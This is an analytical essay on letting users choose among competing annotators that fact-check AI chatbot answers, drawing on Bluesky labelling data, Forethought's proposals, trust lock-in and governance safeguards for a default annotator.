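A complaints procedure can correct a bad note, but an annotator whose notes everybody sees would still have a lot of power. One way to reduce that power is to let each user choose among several annotators of the same AI answers. One user might choose a doctors' association for medical questions and a newspaper for politics, and another might choose neither.

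The idea comes from social media. In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", which it described as "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers". Outside organisations would rank posts, filter them or check facts, and users would choose which organisations to rely on. The group was mainly concerned about concentrated power, and it wanted many intermediaries to make decisions that a single chief executive makes now. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) develops the proposal and suggests that it may soon apply to AI agents too.

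### Browser layer or open interface

A browser extension can add notes to a chatbot's answers without the AI company's permission. It reads the answer, picks out the factual claims, asks the user's chosen annotators for notes and displays whatever they send back. NewsGuard's extension already does something similar for citations. But extensions don't work inside a chatbot's own phone app, and a redesign of the chatbot's website can break them. The browser's maker also decides which extensions to allow, and it may have its own chatbot, as Google does with Chrome and Gemini.

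Alternatively, the AI company could let outside annotators connect to its chatbot through an interface. The company would send them the claims in each answer, perhaps with the pages the chatbot consulted, and leave space on the screen for their notes. This would work on phones and give annotators better information. However, the company would decide who may connect, what they receive and how prominently their notes appear, and it could restrict access later. Hogg and colleagues say that middleware depends on platforms' cooperation, and that X took steps toward opening up to it but then became less open.

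Either design could expose private conversations to several organisations instead of one, unless software on the user's device matched the notes to the answers.

Somebody must also decide what users see before they choose an annotator. An AI company could offer forty and still determine what most people read by setting the default.

### What happened on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network with 41 million users at the end of 2025, comes closest to a working example. Anyone can run a service that labels posts or accounts. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains that the service only publishes the labels, and each user's app shows, hides or ignores them according to the user's settings. Bluesky's own labelling service is on by default, and users can subscribe to as many others as they like.

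Opt-in annotation does less harm to the people it describes than a note that everybody sees. One independent service, for example, labels people with the private school they attended and its current fees. Willison reports that some of the people labelled resent this, and that the service deliberately includes those who had scholarships. Showing a fee of £46,740 beside the name of someone who never paid it is misleading, but only subscribers see it.

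*Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) found 307 active labelling services on Bluesky in April 2025. The independent ones had issued 34.5 million labels, nearly three times as many as Bluesky's own. These figures don't measure how many people saw the labels.

Blocklists give a better idea of take-up. A user who subscribes to one automatically blocks every account on it, including accounts that its creator adds later. Only 2.52 percent of users subscribed to any. The 100 most popular lists, created by just 79 people, accounted for 66.3 percent of subscribers, so many users who chose their own moderators still relied on the same small group.

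Bluesky's custom feeds, which let outsiders choose and rank posts, show a similar pattern. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) covers 88,302 feeds and uses likes as a substitute for subscriptions, which Bluesky doesn't publish. By that measure, 39,233 feeds had no subscribers. The median among the rest was 3, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. Although there were many feeds, most relied on a single outside tool, SkyFeed, which earlier research found hosted 85 percent of feeds in 2024.

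Most of the people who run feeds are unpaid hobbyists, and volunteers have struggled with labelling too. Aegis, which served mainly LGBTQ and marginalised users, was one of the first services to receive a $500 grant from Bluesky's $10,000 *Labeling Services Microgrants* fund. It closed in June 2024 after users accused its moderators of bad behaviour and improper labelling. Another volunteer service, Taurus, tried to fill the gap but soon closed because of the workload and lack of support. *Last Month in Bluesky* (2024) calls Aegis and Taurus the two biggest services dedicated to moderation.

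Some governments have obtained annotators that are close to compulsory. Bluesky runs separate labelling services for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with those governments' demands, and people who connect from those countries cannot change the settings. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) found that these services had issued few labels, with 31 in Turkey and none in India or Russia. Still, they show that a government can get around user choice by requiring a service that users there cannot switch off.

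Most of Bluesky's official labels concern nudity, spam or rudeness, so they provide little evidence of how well competing annotators would judge facts. Bluesky's take-up figures are probably a better guide to take-up elsewhere, though they may overstate it, since a network that advertises user control should attract people who want it.

### A context layer for the whole web

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a more ambitious version in *Design Sketches* (2025), called "community notes for everything". Each note would be a small card beside a questionable claim anywhere on the web, with evidence and a link to a longer explanation. AI systems would write the notes, and another AI system would predict whether a broad range of readers would find each one helpful. A note could then appear before anyone had rated it, and readers' reactions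 would later show whether the prediction was right.

Forethought estimates that annotating a post would take about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that AI models produce), including deciding whether the post needs a note. At late-2025 prices for good models, this would cost between one and ten cents. For a post with 10,000 readers, that is at most a thousandth of a cent per reader.

A private AI answer has only one reader. If checking an answer cost the same as checking a post, checking ten a day would cost that reader $3 to $30 a month per annotator. Long answers would cost more, although AI prices may fall. Annotators could save money by reusing notes on recurring claims, but that would favour the largest ones. An annotator with a million users could attach one note about pensions to thousands of answers, while a new competitor would pay as much to write a note that only a few dozen people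 saw.

### How trust locks in

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a further advantage for whoever starts early, which it calls trust lock-in. Applied to annotators, the argument runs as follows:

1. An annotator launches before there are good alternatives, and people start using it.
2. They get used to it and come to trust it, whether or not its notes deserve that.
3. Newcomers take its popularity as a sign of quality, and AI companies make it their default, which brings more users.
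4. When people ask about other annotators, its notes praise its own record and cast doubt on theirs.
5. A better annotator arrives, but most people hear about it from the one they already use.

The fourth step applies only to tools that tell people what to believe. Unlike most products, an annotator can comment on its competitors, and its developer has a commercial reason to let it do so even if nobody intends to deceive. Someone with a political agenda could also build an annotator that only appears neutral, but Forethought thinks an early, mediocre tool is the more likely problem.

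Competition does not reliably prevent this. Suppose an established annotator has 900,000 users and a better one has 100,000. Nobody switches, but new users keep arriving. A fifth of them compare the two carefully and choose the better one, while the rest copy existing users in proportion to their numbers. The established annotator's share is then:

share = 0.9 × (total users / 1 million)^−0.2

The better annotator catches up only when there are about 19 million users. If one newcomer in twenty compares the annotators, the exponent becomes −0.05 and catching up would take more than 100 billion users, so in practice it never happens. Real users sometimes switch annotators, which would speed up the process, but a recommendation from the established annotator would slow it down.

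Comparing annotators is hard. People consult an annotator because they can't judge the answer themselves, so they often can't judge the note either. They may choose the annotator that sounds most confident. Opening the system to competing annotators doesn't guarantee variety. On X, one of the company's own programs came to write most of the AI notes displayed.

Forethought notes that people who lose trust in their sources eventually build new ways to check them, but it worries that AI will change the information around them faster than they can adapt. It wants trustworthy groups to start early, since some tool will get a first-mover advantage whether or not they do. AI companies could weaken lock-in by showing notes from two annotators on the same answer, so that users see when the annotators disagree. They could also assign each new user a default at random from several qualified annotators,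 so that no annotator could rely on being every new user's default.

### Flattery and indifference

People may choose annotators that tell them what they want to hear. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) describes AI systems that help people hold on to false beliefs indefinitely. An annotator could do this by flagging every answer its subscribers dislike. Gooen calls the scenario speculative fiction, but Bluesky's blocklists suggest that politics does influence such choices. Among the 15 blocklists with the most subscribers, six political lists, covering targets such as "MAGA" and "Elon Musk", had a total of 721,792 subscriptions, compared with 215,746 for three lists against spammers and people who copy content in bulk.

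Annotation isolates users less than blocking does, because they still see the answer and can tell what their annotator disputes. Many questions also have little to do with politics, and people of all parties want the right dosage of a medicine. But on immigration or abortion, the objection about isolation is strong. The best remedy may be to show everyone notes chosen by bridging, beside the notes from annotators they picked. That would mean keeping one shared annotator, so all the questions about who controls it would remain.

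A larger problem is that most people will never choose an annotator. *Design Sketches* accepts this and recommends building such tools into platforms that people already use. *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* argues instead that people's AI assistants will trace where a claim came from, even though people usually won't bother to. This would work well if the assistant were independent, but for many people it will come from the same company as the answer. If someone asks Gemini to choose an annotator for Gemini's answers, the decision goes back to Google.

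In Columbia News' *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control*, the legal scholar Olivier Sylvain objects more generally that treating the user as the solution "doubles down on the problem we have now", because platforms know far more than their users and exploit the difference. An AI company, for example, would know which annotators flagged its answers least and could list them first.

Letting users choose their annotator can be useful even if few of them do, because everyone benefits if journalists and researchers compare annotators and publicise their mistakes. Forethought expects most of the gain from its tools to come this way, since people have less reason to lie when they know others can easily check their claims. But this does not settle who should choose the default for users who don't choose for themselves.

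### Money and sabotage

Paid annotators will reach few people. Only about 30 percent of internet users use ad blockers, even though these are mostly free and have an obvious benefit. *Design Sketches* replies that experts can pass on the benefits of annotators, much as people rely on weather forecasts without looking at satellite data. A journalist with a good annotator may publish fewer mistakes, but that won't help someone who gets a wrong answer about their tax return in a private chat.

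A fee on AI companies could pay for annotators that are free to users, but the money would be difficult to divide. Paying annotators by the number of users who choose them would reward popularity and strengthen lock-in. If every annotator received the same amount, people would have an incentive to set up dozens of them. Limiting equal payments to annotators that pass an audit would avoid both problems but would give the auditor a good deal of power.

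Some annotators may exist mainly to discredit honest ones. Forethought expects unreliable sources to attack tools that expose them, and perhaps to create rival tools. Russia's Global Fact-Checking Network shows that this tactic appeals to governments. Automation makes it easier. *AI for AI for Epistemics* points out that good misinformation tracking currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Once AI can do most of the work, anyone with enough computing power can compete. A government could launch twenty annotators that all dispute the same honest one, and it would succeed if readers gave up on annotators.

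Forethought proposes making annotators open to inspection so that outsiders can determine which deserve trust. This would help a researcher more than a reader who sees two annotators accusing each other of lying. AI companies could exclude annotators that hide their owners or refuse to publish their decisions. Such a rule would keep out the crudest fakes, but whoever enforced it could also keep out honest critics.

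### Safeguards for the default annotator

Most people will keep the annotator they start with, so the default needs much the same protection against capture as an annotator with a monopoly. Several safeguards would help, though none would rule out capture.

An endowment would stop a funder from threatening to withhold next year's money, as Meta can with its Oversight Board. At a return of 4 percent, an annotator that spent $10 million a year would need an endowment of $250 million. Raising it from several AI companies, foundations and governments would make it harder for any one donor to dictate terms. But donors have most influence before the annotator exists, when they agree on its purpose and first trustees. An AI company might donate on condition that the annotator never examined answers about AI companies.

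Staggered appointments make a sudden takeover harder. Suppose nine people oversee the annotator, each serving nine years, with one seat opening every year. A government that controlled the appointments would need five years to choose a majority. It could gain influence much sooner by persuading the existing board to hire a friendly chief editor, because the staff decide which answers to examine and how to word the notes.

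If the annotator publishes its code and decisions, nobody can quietly change the rules to favour a company or party. Publication also allows outside audits. Singh and colleagues could check Bluesky's default labelling service because Bluesky publishes its labels. They agreed with 83.7 percent of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. But in a random sample of 1,000 posts, the service had labelled only 22 percent of those they considered harmful. They could find the missed posts because posts on Bluesky are public. When AI answers are private, an interested party could get the annotator to overlook a subject, and the published decisions would not show it.

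Regular audits, including tests for political bias, would catch an annotator whose written rules are fair but whose notes favour one side. But if the annotator hires and pays the auditor, anyone who has captured the annotator can choose a lenient auditor. It would be safer to let any qualified researcher run an audit, with money from a separate fund.

Correction deadlines address a subtler kind of favouritism, in which an annotator leaves a false flag on a candidate's statements until the election is over. A three-day limit would prevent most of this. But if disputed notes disappeared automatically at the deadline, a company with a large legal department could remove accurate criticism by filing 5,000 complaints in a week. Keeping the notes up and marking them as disputed would remove that incentive, though the complaints would still take up time the annotator's staff could have spent on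 new notes about the company.

An expiry date is the most direct remedy for trust lock-in. The annotator's mandate might end after five years unless it won an open competition, so that familiarity alone would not keep it in place. As the date approached, the annotator might go easy on whoever judged the competition. Judges could reduce this risk by comparing several annotators' notes on the same answers without knowing who wrote them. If the annotator lost, its endowment should pass to the winner, because it could otherwise spend $10 million a year telling its old users not to trust its replacement.
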